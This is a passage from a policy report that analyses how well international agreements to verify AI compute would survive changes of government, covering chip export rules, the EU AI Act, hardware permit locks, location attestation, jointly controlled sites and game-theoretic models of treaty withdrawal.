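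Chinese companies could also rent time on chips in other countries. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The November 2026 rule changed this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need one to send such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

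The set amount equals about 750 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations but only about 39 days to perform 10^24. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to detect by satellite. To show that they don't know of any forbidden use, exporters are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre won't provide this information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before selling, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

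This is a serious attempt to find out who is using compute abroad, but it may not last. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS used another interim final rule, which let it skip much of the normal process. BIS had also supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access. WilmerHale takes that as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law, and companies could make the same argument in court.

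BIS also now says that its 2023 rule already prohibited this kind of renting, a position that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes as surprising. So an agency can change what a rule requires without changing its text. A and B should expect the same problem with words such as "training run".

### Laws that are harder to undo

The European Union's AI Act is a regulation that binds all member states. To repeal it, the European Commission would have to propose a new law, and the European Parliament and the member governments would have to approve that law.

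Under the Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest the presumption, but must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. A site like B's could do the whole run in about three days, so the Commission might not be notified until after training had finished. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

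These duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding documents, testing models, ordering developers to withdraw models from the market and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can ask for the source code when it tests a model, but these provisions don't explicitly allow it to enter a data centre and count the chips.

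The EU has already delayed other parts of the Act. A law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the duties on AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission's new powers over large models still began on time, which is mildly encouraging. The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold on its own, unless Parliament or the member governments object.

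Some US states have acted where the federal government withdrew. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state's emergency office and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Neither law replaces the federal list of large computing clusters.

Trump can't revoke a state law by executive order. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, a slower and less certain method. California will have a new governor in January 2027, but the legislature would have to agree to any repeal.

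### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. But in November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

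Trump and Xi started again in September 2026 with the dialogue and incident channel. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", and its fact sheet does not define an incident, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that by mid-November neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

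The dialogue was due to meet again by November. Before the summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the more general Chinese account, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet.

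Trump also said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*), but the White House did not respond to a request for details. Press coverage of the summit does not mention a separate session of the AI dialogue.

The November result is therefore formally weaker than the 2024 one, though it covers more military decisions. It also seems to depend on the two men who made it. Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

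The White House has also asked American companies for promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor might learn a good deal about how a company uses its chips, but the company could stop cooperating without breaking any law.

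### Can anyone inspect the compute?

| Measure | Legal form | Position in late November 2026 | What others can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| US duty to report large runs and clusters | Executive order | Revoked after less than 15 months | Nothing now; company reports before |
| Chip-export framework of January 2025 | Interim final rule | Never enforced, and rescinded after 22 months | Nothing |
| US rule on renting chips | Interim final rule | In force since 19 November 2026 | Exporters' records and licence applications |
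| EU duties above 10^25 operations | EU regulation | In force, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Documents and the model |
| California's SB 53 | State law | In force since January 2026 | Safety plans and incident reports |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise | Signed 29 September 2026 | Whatever a company shows its auditor |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Political statements | Agreed in September 2026 | Nothing |

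None of these lets one state enter another's data centre and check what the chips are computing. The closest existing practice is the *end-use check*, in which American export officers visit a foreign buyer, with its government's consent, to see whether goods are where they should be. China had been slow to allow these visits. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a government held up a check for 60 days, it would restrict sales to the buyer, and could blacklist the buyer after another 60 days. China let some checks go ahead, and in December BIS removed about two dozen Chinese companies from its list of buyers it couldn't verify.

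This is a small example of a deadline helping inspectors gain access. But the officers mainly checked where goods were and who had them. They didn't rerun anyone's calculations, and Chinese officers got no matching right to visit American buyers.

### What carries over to a treaty

The American record broadly fits the usual ranking of legal forms by durability. Trump ended an executive order in a day, while the state laws he disliked have remained in force. But a rule can stop working long before anyone repeals it, as happened with the chip-export framework. B could ratify the treaty, pass a strong law on record-keeping and then quietly tell its officials not to enforce it. A would therefore learn more by checking that usable records keep arriving than by reading B's laws.

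It is too early to conclude that the European and Californian rules are durable. SB 53 has been in force for about 11 months and the Commission's enforcement powers for less than four. Biden's order was also still in force after 11 months, but a new president who had campaigned against it later revoked it. None of the newer rules has yet been through a similar change of leadership.

These cases are also weak evidence of how a state would behave if another state were relying on its promise. When Trump revoked the reporting duty, no foreign government lost information it had been receiving, so none had a reason to retaliate. Before leaving an agreement with A, B would have to consider how A might respond, which could make B more cautious.

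Foreign pressure can also help remove a rule. BIS put its ownership rule on hold as part of a trade truce with China, which in return suspended new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. If A and B were in a trade dispute, either might offer to relax inspections in exchange for something it wanted more.

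## Can hardware, location or shared custody make reversal harder?

If B can trade away its inspection rules in a tariff dispute, A may want a safeguard that B's leaders can't cancel with a signature. Engineers could build limits into the chips. The two states could also keep the chips where B can't easily seize them, or agree to have fewer of them. All of these depend on somebody to hold a key, guard a building or stop shipments, and whoever does so is also subject to political pressure.

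### What nuclear scholars mean by irreversible

Members of the NPT agreed in 2000 that nuclear disarmament should be irreversible, but they have never agreed on a definition. *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011), a study for the London verification centre VERTIC, treats irreversibility as a scale based on how difficult and costly it would be to rearm. The scale runs from a state that takes its bombs apart but keeps the parts and the factories to one that gives up its weapons and every means of making them.

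Ritchie (2023) explains in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that a state needs both the capacity and the intention to reverse disarmament. Capacity includes materials, expertise and infrastructure, while intention depends on what people believe the weapons are for. He points out that a weapons programme lasts only if somebody keeps funding it, training recruits and repairing the plants. Disarmament is therefore hardest to undo when the skills, institutions and beliefs behind the weapons have disappeared along with the hardware. He admits that this is partly speculation, since no established nuclear power has disarmed.

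B would be a hard case by this standard. Ritchie notes that a country with a civil nuclear industry is better placed to rearm. Similarly, B's commercial AI companies would keep thousands of engineers in practice.

In *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, a study from a Vienna research centre, Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025) conclude that no disarmament is irreversible on technical grounds, because a state that accepts the costs can always rebuild. They also find that the measures that inspire the most confidence tend to be the most intrusive and expensive. They cite an earlier proposal to judge irreversibility by how expensive, difficult and slow rebuilding would be, and how likely others would be to notice.

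Good verification doesn't guarantee that reversal will be hard. Inspectors could verify B's site perfectly, and B would still be 29 days from a forbidden model. But *The Role of Verification in Supporting Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Muti, Christopher and Stott, 2023) argues that verification and irreversibility support each other. That seems right here too, because slowing B down is useful mainly if A notices in time to act.

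Keeping disarmament reversible can also make it easier to accept. After the Cold War, the United States dismantled thousands of warheads but kept others intact in reserve. In *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament*, Ford (2024), a former senior US nonproliferation official, believes that without this reserve the country would have cut its deployed weapons more slowly and might have stopped sooner. The claim can't be proved, but it is plausible. B's parliament might likewise agree to store chips that it would never agree to shred. But a later government that wanted to break the treaty could then use the stored chips.

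### Permission that runs out

Suppose engineers attach a small secure processor to each of B's chips, in a case that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe such a device, which can control which other chips the chip it is attached to works with. This control could be enough to stop a large training run.

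A licensing body would sign a digital permit that names the chips and gives an expiry date. B's operator would load the permit, and the processors would check the signature before letting all 100,000 chips work together. If the permit expired without a replacement, the processors would split the chips into separate groups of 128, like the pods described earlier. The site could still serve customers, but a single group would need about 62 years to perform 10^26 operations. The operator could load the permit from a file, so the chips wouldn't need a connection to a foreign server, but they would need a clock or usage counter that B couldn't reset.

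On the day B's government changes, the licensing body controls large runs. If it does nothing, the runs stop on the expiry date. This is a big advantage during a coup, because nobody has to work out who is in charge of B or send anyone to the site.

The time this adds depends on how long each permit lasts, $L$, and how long B needs to defeat the lock or replace the chips, $T_{\text{bypass}}$, counted from the day it breaks the treaty. If $L$ is shorter than both the breakout time and the bypass time, then

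$$\text{added time} = T_{\text{bypass}} - L.$$

Suppose permits last a week, B breaks the treaty just after a renewal, and the bypass takes 180 days. B completes about 24% of its run in the first week, waits for the bypass, and finishes on day 202, which is 173 days later than it would have without the lock. If permits last 30 days, B finishes before the first one expires, so the lock adds no delay. A weekly permit also adds no delay if B has already done 9 × 10^25 operations lawfully and needs only three more days. Permits for this site would probably have to expire within a day or two, and sooner as chips get faster.

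The 180 days is only an assumption. B might have found a way around the lock years earlier and kept it secret, in which case the lock adds no time and gives A a false sense of security. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. That is fast for this field, but a working device may not withstand a government with physical access to it.

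The United States has considered something similar to stop smuggling. In 2025 Congressman Bill Foster planned a bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence, according to Reuters. He now intends to propose next year that every advanced chip check its licence before it operates, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). B would be very reluctant to accept this from a rival, because whoever issues the licences can halt its largest AI projects.

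### Chips that prove where they are

*Attestation* is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip or machine about its identity, location or use. To check a chip's location, a server in a known place sends it a random number and times how long the chip takes to return it, signed with a secret key. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives after a round trip of $t$ milliseconds must be within $150t$ km of the server. A reply in 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 km, and using several servers can narrow the area. B could make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but could make it seem nearer only by getting the secret key.

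B would keep complete control of its chips under this system. New leaders could refuse to answer the requests, and A would learn only that 100,000 chips had stopped responding. Location attestation therefore adds nothing to the 29-day breakout time at the declared site.

Requiring chips to respond to regular checks helps more if B secretly moves them somewhere else. In the earlier example of a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, an informant came forward on day 200, which left A 75 days to spare. If the chips had to respond once a week, A could notice a missed response within seven days and have 268 days to spare. A would still have to rule out an innocent explanation, such as a power failure, and wouldn't know where the chips had gone.

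Some of this technology is already in use. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking which chips they have and where. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory location checks, says working prototypes exist for the H100. In March, the US semiconductor industry's trade association called such requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Those doubts look overstated for ordinary customers, since Nvidia is rolling out its tool, but they are more reasonable for a customer like B, which could spend billions on stealing the keys.

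Congress may soon make some kind of check compulsory for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee cleared the act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act was not yet law on 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

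The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the bill as requiring chipmakers to track their chips, but the committee's version was looser. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Commerce Department could accept periodic visits to the buyer instead, and would have a year to impose any requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects that a buyer who knows when auditors are coming can move things before they arrive.

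The bill would not let anyone switch off a smuggled chip. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the drafters of an earlier version avoided mandatory kill switches and left more invasive controls for later study.

China has objected even to the possibility of such controls. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20 chip. The regulator's statement, quoted by TRT World (2025), cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door for remote access or control, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* added that chips should not have kill switches.

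The accusation shows the suspicion a treaty would face, though it isn't evidence that the H20 contained these controls. A location reply can't shut anything down, but B would still find it hard to confirm that a sealed component from one of A's companies does nothing else.

### A site that several states control

A and B could put the 100,000 chips in a third country and give each of several parties a cryptographic key. The machines would start a large run only if enough of the parties had signed the request.

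The number of signatures required matters a great deal when governments change. Suppose A, B and the host each hold one key, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing to cooperate in a given year. If all three must sign, the chance that the site stalls is $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%. If any two are enough, the chance falls to 2.8%, and B's new leaders still can't start a run alone. But B and the host could then approve a run that A opposes. In practice, the refusals wouldn't be independent, since a small host might follow a powerful neighbour.

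When B's government changes, the host still has physical control of the building, so B would have to win over the host or build a new site at home. Building one would usually take 18 to 30 months, though xAI says it had Colossus 1 running in an existing factory in 122 days. Foreign siting might therefore add between four months and two and a half years to B's breakout time, assuming B has no comparable site at home and can still buy chips.

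If the jointly controlled site is in B, soldiers can seize it in an afternoon. After that, only the keys and the chips' own locks delay reversal.

A foreign host could seize the chips too. If it got past the keys, it could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. Dividing the chips equally among several hosts would slow it down. A host that seized one site would need 116 days if there were four sites, and 289 days if there were ten. Ford recalls a similar idea in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan for international control of nuclear technology. If one state seized the shared facilities on its soil, others could seize those on theirs. Ford thinks this kind of arrangement is probably unworkable. With AI, the first state to seize a site would also have a head start.

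Guards and buildings are available today, but the shared computing system is not. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and want governments to start developing it early. B would also have to trust foreigners with some of its most valuable technology, which is probably the main political obstacle.

Putting a data centre in a third country doesn't guarantee its safety in war either. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Amazon confirmed that drones had struck two in the United Arab Emirates directly and that another had damaged the third, in Bahrain, by landing nearby, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). This was the first time military action had disrupted a major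 US technology company's data centre, according to Zawya's *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*.

Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that in mid-September Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, and that its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. According to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, AI data centres tend to be far larger than ordinary cloud facilities like these, and so easier to hit.

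An attack on a treaty site could destroy the inspectors' records along with the chips, so the parties would need copies of the records in other countries. Moving data out during a crisis would also be risky. Amazon told its customers to move their work elsewhere, and the Emirates let some organisations send data abroad despite usually strict rules. A hurried move is sensible for a bank, but at a treaty site it would be a good opportunity to copy a model's weights. The parties would have to agree in advance who could move the weights and where.

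### Taking the chips away

A new government can't use chips that its predecessor has given up. Inspectors would check each chip against the declared list, watch workers destroy it or ship it to storage abroad, and count the chips that remained. Chipmakers would limit new sales to B, and inspectors would monitor their plants.

This works only if both parts hold. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 95,000 *chip-months*, meaning one chip working for one month, at 40% utilisation. If B keeps $N_0$ chips and obtains $M$ new ones each month, it finishes after $t$ months, where

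$$N_0 t + \tfrac{1}{2} M t^2 = 95{,}000.$$

| Chips B keeps | No new chips | 1,000 new chips a month | 5,000 new chips a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 29 days | 28 days |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 7 months | 4.5 months |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 13 months | 6 months |

Cutting the site to 10,000 chips adds about eight and a half months to the breakout time, but a supply of 5,000 new chips a month would cancel more than half of that gain. The supply hardly matters while B has 100,000 chips, but it matters more than anything else once B has only 1,000. A treaty that removed most of B's chips would therefore depend heavily on the governments that control the chip factories.

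Destroying chips needs little new technology. The parties would have to define when a chip counts as destroyed, but this may be easier than the equivalent nuclear problem because a shredded chip is fairly easy to recognise. The IAEA can stop inspecting nuclear material that is "practically irrecoverable", but Mayhew and colleagues report that nobody has managed to agree on technical criteria for that phrase.

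Persuading a government to destroy its chips is much harder. Destroying 90,000 H100s, at about $30,000 each, would cost B $2.7 billion, plus whatever it could have earned from them. B would expect A to make similar cuts. Such an agreement would also be much stricter than a duty to declare large runs. B would still have any models it had already trained, and could run them on its remaining chips.

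Storage would be easier to accept, for the reason Ford gives. Suppose B keeps 10,000 chips and puts 90,000 in a warehouse abroad, which releases them on six months' notice. B could train on the 10,000 while it waited and finish a run in a little over six months, compared with nine and a half if it had destroyed the other 90,000. A would give up about three months, but B's request for the chips would be a public warning, and B's new leaders would have a lawful alternative to cheating. The warehouse's host would have to refuse to release the chips early, even to a friendly government.

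### If A's government changes

These designs can also give A's next government a new way to pressure B. If A issues the permits, it could withhold them during a trade dispute unrelated to AI safety. If A controls the supply of chips, it could demand concessions in exchange for replacement parts.

American chip policy gives B reason to worry. In January 2026 the United States opened the way for H200 sales to China. By early December Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, and Congress was close to passing tighter limits, as Eastland reports. Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November midterm elections and will take control in January. Also in November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied it directly, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). B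 could hardly treat a permit from an American company as independent of the White House.

Congress may make American policy steadier, but not in a way that would reassure B. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill cleared for the defence package, would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to chip export rules. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, the bill could make it harder for future administrations to loosen the restrictions, but B would be more worried about a future administration tightening them.

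A treaty could limit the damage by requiring permits only for large training runs, so that A couldn't shut down B's hospitals by refusing to renew one. A's own large runs could also need permits that B helps to issue, so that A would risk its own projects by blocking B's. Or a body with several members could issue permits to both sides by majority vote. As with the network taps, B would still want to take some of the processors apart, and it might have to reveal any flaw it found before A agreed to fix it.

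Controls in American chips would do little about chips that B makes itself. Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was close to zero in August 2026, so a lock on its new products would cover few of the chips those data centres are now buying. The treaty could require B's factories to install the same locks, but then A would have to trust sealed components made by B.

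## Can an agreement make leaving more costly than staying?

Locks and foreign sites limit how fast B can break away. A treaty's terms can also give B's leaders less reason to break away, by making the agreement worth more to them than a lead over A. That is harder if either side expects the next government to end the deal.

### A model of the choice

The following model uses invented numbers for illustration. Each year, A and B each choose whether to hold back or race to build stronger AI. If both hold back, each gets $R$. If one races while the other holds back, the racer gets $T$, the gain from breaking the agreement first. The agreement then collapses, and from the next year on each side gets $P$, the yearly value of open rivalry. $T$ is larger than $R$, which is larger than $P$.

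Let $d$ be the weight that leaders put on next year compared with this year, and let $q$ be the yearly chance that a new government in either country ends the deal. If that happens, both sides go back to getting $P$ from then on.

Open rivalry for ever is worth $P/(1-d)$, so breaking first is worth

$$T + \frac{dP}{1-d}.$$

Let $V$ be the value of staying. B gets $R$ this year, and next year the deal has either survived or ended:

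$$V = R + d\left[(1-q)V + q\,\frac{P}{1-d}\right].$$

Subtracting the value of open rivalry from each option shows what B gains over rivalry. Breaking first gains it $T-P$, and staying gains it

$$V - \frac{P}{1-d} = \frac{R-P}{1-d(1-q)}.$$

Staying is at least as good if the second amount is at least as large as the first, which rearranges to

$$d(1-q) \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

Suppose $R=3$, $P=1$ and $d=0.9$. If $T=5$, the right-hand side is 0.5, and restraint holds as long as $q$ is at most about 44%. If $T=10$, the right-hand side is about 0.78, and the limit on $q$ falls to about 14%.

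For comparison, suppose a country votes every four years, the opposition has a 50% chance of winning, and half of all opposition governments would end the deal. The risk that the country ends the deal is then about 7% a year. If both countries have this risk, $q$ is about 13%, just inside the limit at $T=10$. B might therefore break a deal it likes because it expects A's next president to end the deal.

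### What the model leaves out

The model's most doubtful assumption is that the gain from breaking the agreement first lasts only one year. B would keep the AI system it had trained. Suppose this gives B a small lead worth an extra 1 in every later year, so that B gets 2 instead of 1 after the collapse. Even at $T=5$, the tolerable $q$ then falls from 44% to about 6%, a larger drop than doubling the one-off gain causes.

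The model also assumes that A notices within a year if B breaks the agreement, and never falsely accuses B. If A doesn't notice, B can keep collecting $T$. A false alarm is as harmful as a hostile new government, because the agreement never recovers from either. With $T$ at 10 and $q$ at 10%, the agreement works only if the yearly chance of a false alarm is no more than about 4%.

The payoffs from staying and leaving can also change with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause in which a leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop improving their AI but keep adding computing capacity. With that added capacity, a follower that secretly restarted development could match the leader's paused AI sooner. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause, but less than six by month 24. As the leader's time to respond shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring,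 until the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement.

In Gan's example, a voluntary agreement can last 18.9 months, or 25.5 months if both countries also do verified safety research. Halving the cost of monitoring as well extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the first day. Gan takes several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't claim to have estimated them, so the decimal places mean little. But the same group proposes that the United States and China pause for five years, nearly twice as long as the longest of these agreements.

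Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use another simple model and are more hopeful. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which summarises it, an agreement would be stable if quick detection keeps a cheat's chance of winning the race to 75% or less, both sides see at least a 10% risk of catastrophe from uncoordinated development, and neither thinks winning is more than about 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. At these limits, if losing is worth nothing, cheating has an expected value of 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, roughly the same as the value of 1 for staying. In this model, a leader who thought victory was worth three times the status quo, or that there was no danger, would leave.

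Restraint is not guaranteed even when it can hold. If each side expects the other to race, both will, as Gan also finds.

### What treaty terms can change

Treaty terms can work on any of these quantities. The table starts from the hard case, $T=10$.

| Change | New values | Highest tolerable $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | $T=10$, $R=3$ | 14% |
| A penalty takes 2 from the gain | $T=8$, $R=3$ | 21% |
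| Shared benefits add 1 a year | $T=10$, $R=4$ | 26% |
| Both | $T=8$, $R=4$ | 37% |

*Shared benefits* might be access to each other's AI markets or to the results of joint safety research. If B could collect the year's benefits and then break the treaty, $T$ would rise to 11 as well, and the 26% would fall to 22%. A should therefore release benefits only after each clean inspection.

Benefits discourage withdrawal more if they reach domestic groups whose support a new government needs. If B's AI companies could sell in A's market only while the treaty lasted, they would lobby any new leader to stay in, which would lower $q$. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade in those chemicals with countries outside it, and no member has left. But that treaty was easier to sustain, because chemical companies could sell substitutes and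 nobody expected refrigerants to bring global dominance. B would also have companies and generals who expected to gain from a race.

*Automatic penalties* lower $T$ because A doesn't have to assemble a coalition after each breach. But in Iran's case, snapback restored the sanctions on schedule without getting the inspectors back in. Once A has imposed its whole penalty, B has little left to lose. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or the suspension of market access, which would leave A with further penalties to impose.

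*Longer notice* gives A time to prepare, which lowers $T$. It also lowers $q$, because a later government may cancel the notice, as the Gambia's did. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members would have time to react if a country outside the treaty started building. About 70% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier comparison have longer notice periods. Four months also seems short for B, which has already built its site and could finish four runs of 10^26 operations in that time.

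*Duties that survive withdrawal* can backfire. If B must still admit some inspectors after it leaves, rivalry becomes less dangerous for both sides, and $P$ rises. Both sides then fear collapse less, which makes breaking first more attractive. If $P$ rises from 1 to 2, the surviving duties have to cut $T$ from 10 to 6.5 to keep the tolerable $q$ unchanged. The surviving duties should therefore take away B's advantage, for example by requiring it to keep its chips under seal.

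The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires 12 months' notice to withdraw, and a member that is in an armed conflict when the notice runs out stays bound until the conflict ends. No country with nuclear weapons has joined, so nobody knows whether a government that would gain from breaking this rule would follow it.

*Revising the threshold* keeps $T$ from growing as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall 27-fold in the three years between the review conferences they propose. If changing the threshold requires both sides' consent, the side that prefers a lax one can block a reduction. A and B could instead have the threshold fall each year unless both agree to stop it.

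States also need some prospect that the limits will loosen, or $R$ will look like a permanent sacrifice. Finke compared the exit terms of eight arms control and environmental agreements and found that none specifies conditions under which the whole treaty ends. For AI, Finke proposes five years of restrictions, during which a new organisation would work out which safety conditions justify relaxing them. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the restrictions for two years or end them.

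In the model, a firm end date would make the agreement fail. In the last year neither side has a future agreement to protect, so both race. Knowing that, neither has a reason to hold back the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Real governments are rarely so consistent, but Finke expects developers to spend the final months preparing to expand if they are confident that nobody will renew the deal. A five-year term is safer if both sides think renewal is likely.

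### The draft superintelligence treaty

Scher and colleagues have drafted a full treaty with much stricter terms than the one between A and B. They want to stop anyone from building *superintelligence*, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

The draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a level B's site could reach in about seven hours. Further training of an existing model may not exceed 10^23 operations. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations starts, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s must be in a monitored facility. The draft exempts smaller clusters because 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

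An executive council, at first only the United States and China, oversees all this. If a member raises a concern about another, the accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The council can then demand more monitoring, call for sanctions or make the country give up hardware. As a last resort, members may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI facilities. The other members agree in advance not to retaliate if an action is necessary and proportionate.

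A country can withdraw on much the same grounds as under the NPT, with 12 months' notice. But during those months it must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After it leaves, it can still face Protective Actions if others find credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

These terms would lower $T$ a great deal if a departing state obeyed them. But a government that had decided to race would be unlikely to surrender its chips first. It would do better to shut inspectors out without notice, so a harsh exit clause may turn lawful withdrawals into secret or sudden ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce and point to North Korea, which accepted sanctions in order to build nuclear weapons.

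The larger weakness is that the council needs consensus for every decision to act, including ordering a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. China or the United States could therefore veto an inspection of itself or block any finding that its own air strike was unjustified. The draft gives both countries all the data the inspectorate collects and relies on each to investigate the other. That may be realistic, but the two most important members would still be policing each other much as they would without a treaty.

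*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this particular veto. Its 15-member council, which includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, can approve a challenge inspection by majority vote. B could be outvoted, which would help verification but give B a strong reason not to sign.

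### When checking helps an enemy

B may have a good security reason to resist inspection. Daley summarises how the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. If A needs more access than B can safely allow, they can't make a deal, even if both want restraint.

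How often this happens depends on the technology. Daley cites Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, stay in one place and have no civilian use, so a state can count them from space. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector who goes inside to check may learn trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

Satellites can see B's data centre, but it may serve ordinary customers, scientists and the army in the same week. To rule out a secret run, A's inspectors must account for more than nine-tenths of the site's yearly work. In doing so, they could learn how often the machines fail, which military projects use them and how quickly B could mobilise its computing power in a crisis.

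The United States faced this problem in 1987, during the INF Treaty talks. It had demanded very intrusive inspections, but when the Soviet Union proved willing to accept them, the United States scaled back its own proposal, partly to protect American intelligence sites and defence companies.

Coe and Vaynman's argument also shows a gap in Gan's calculation, which counts the resources that monitoring uses up but, as Gan acknowledges, leaves out the danger of being seen. Halving the price of a network tap may help B very little if A can still use the tap to find targets.

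Daley proposes what he calls filterability, which means that inspection equipment should separate the fact A needs from everything else, and B should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks. Nobody has shown that this approach would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state, and A's analysts will keep getting better at drawing conclusions from data that looks harmless.

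### Who decides how much proof is enough

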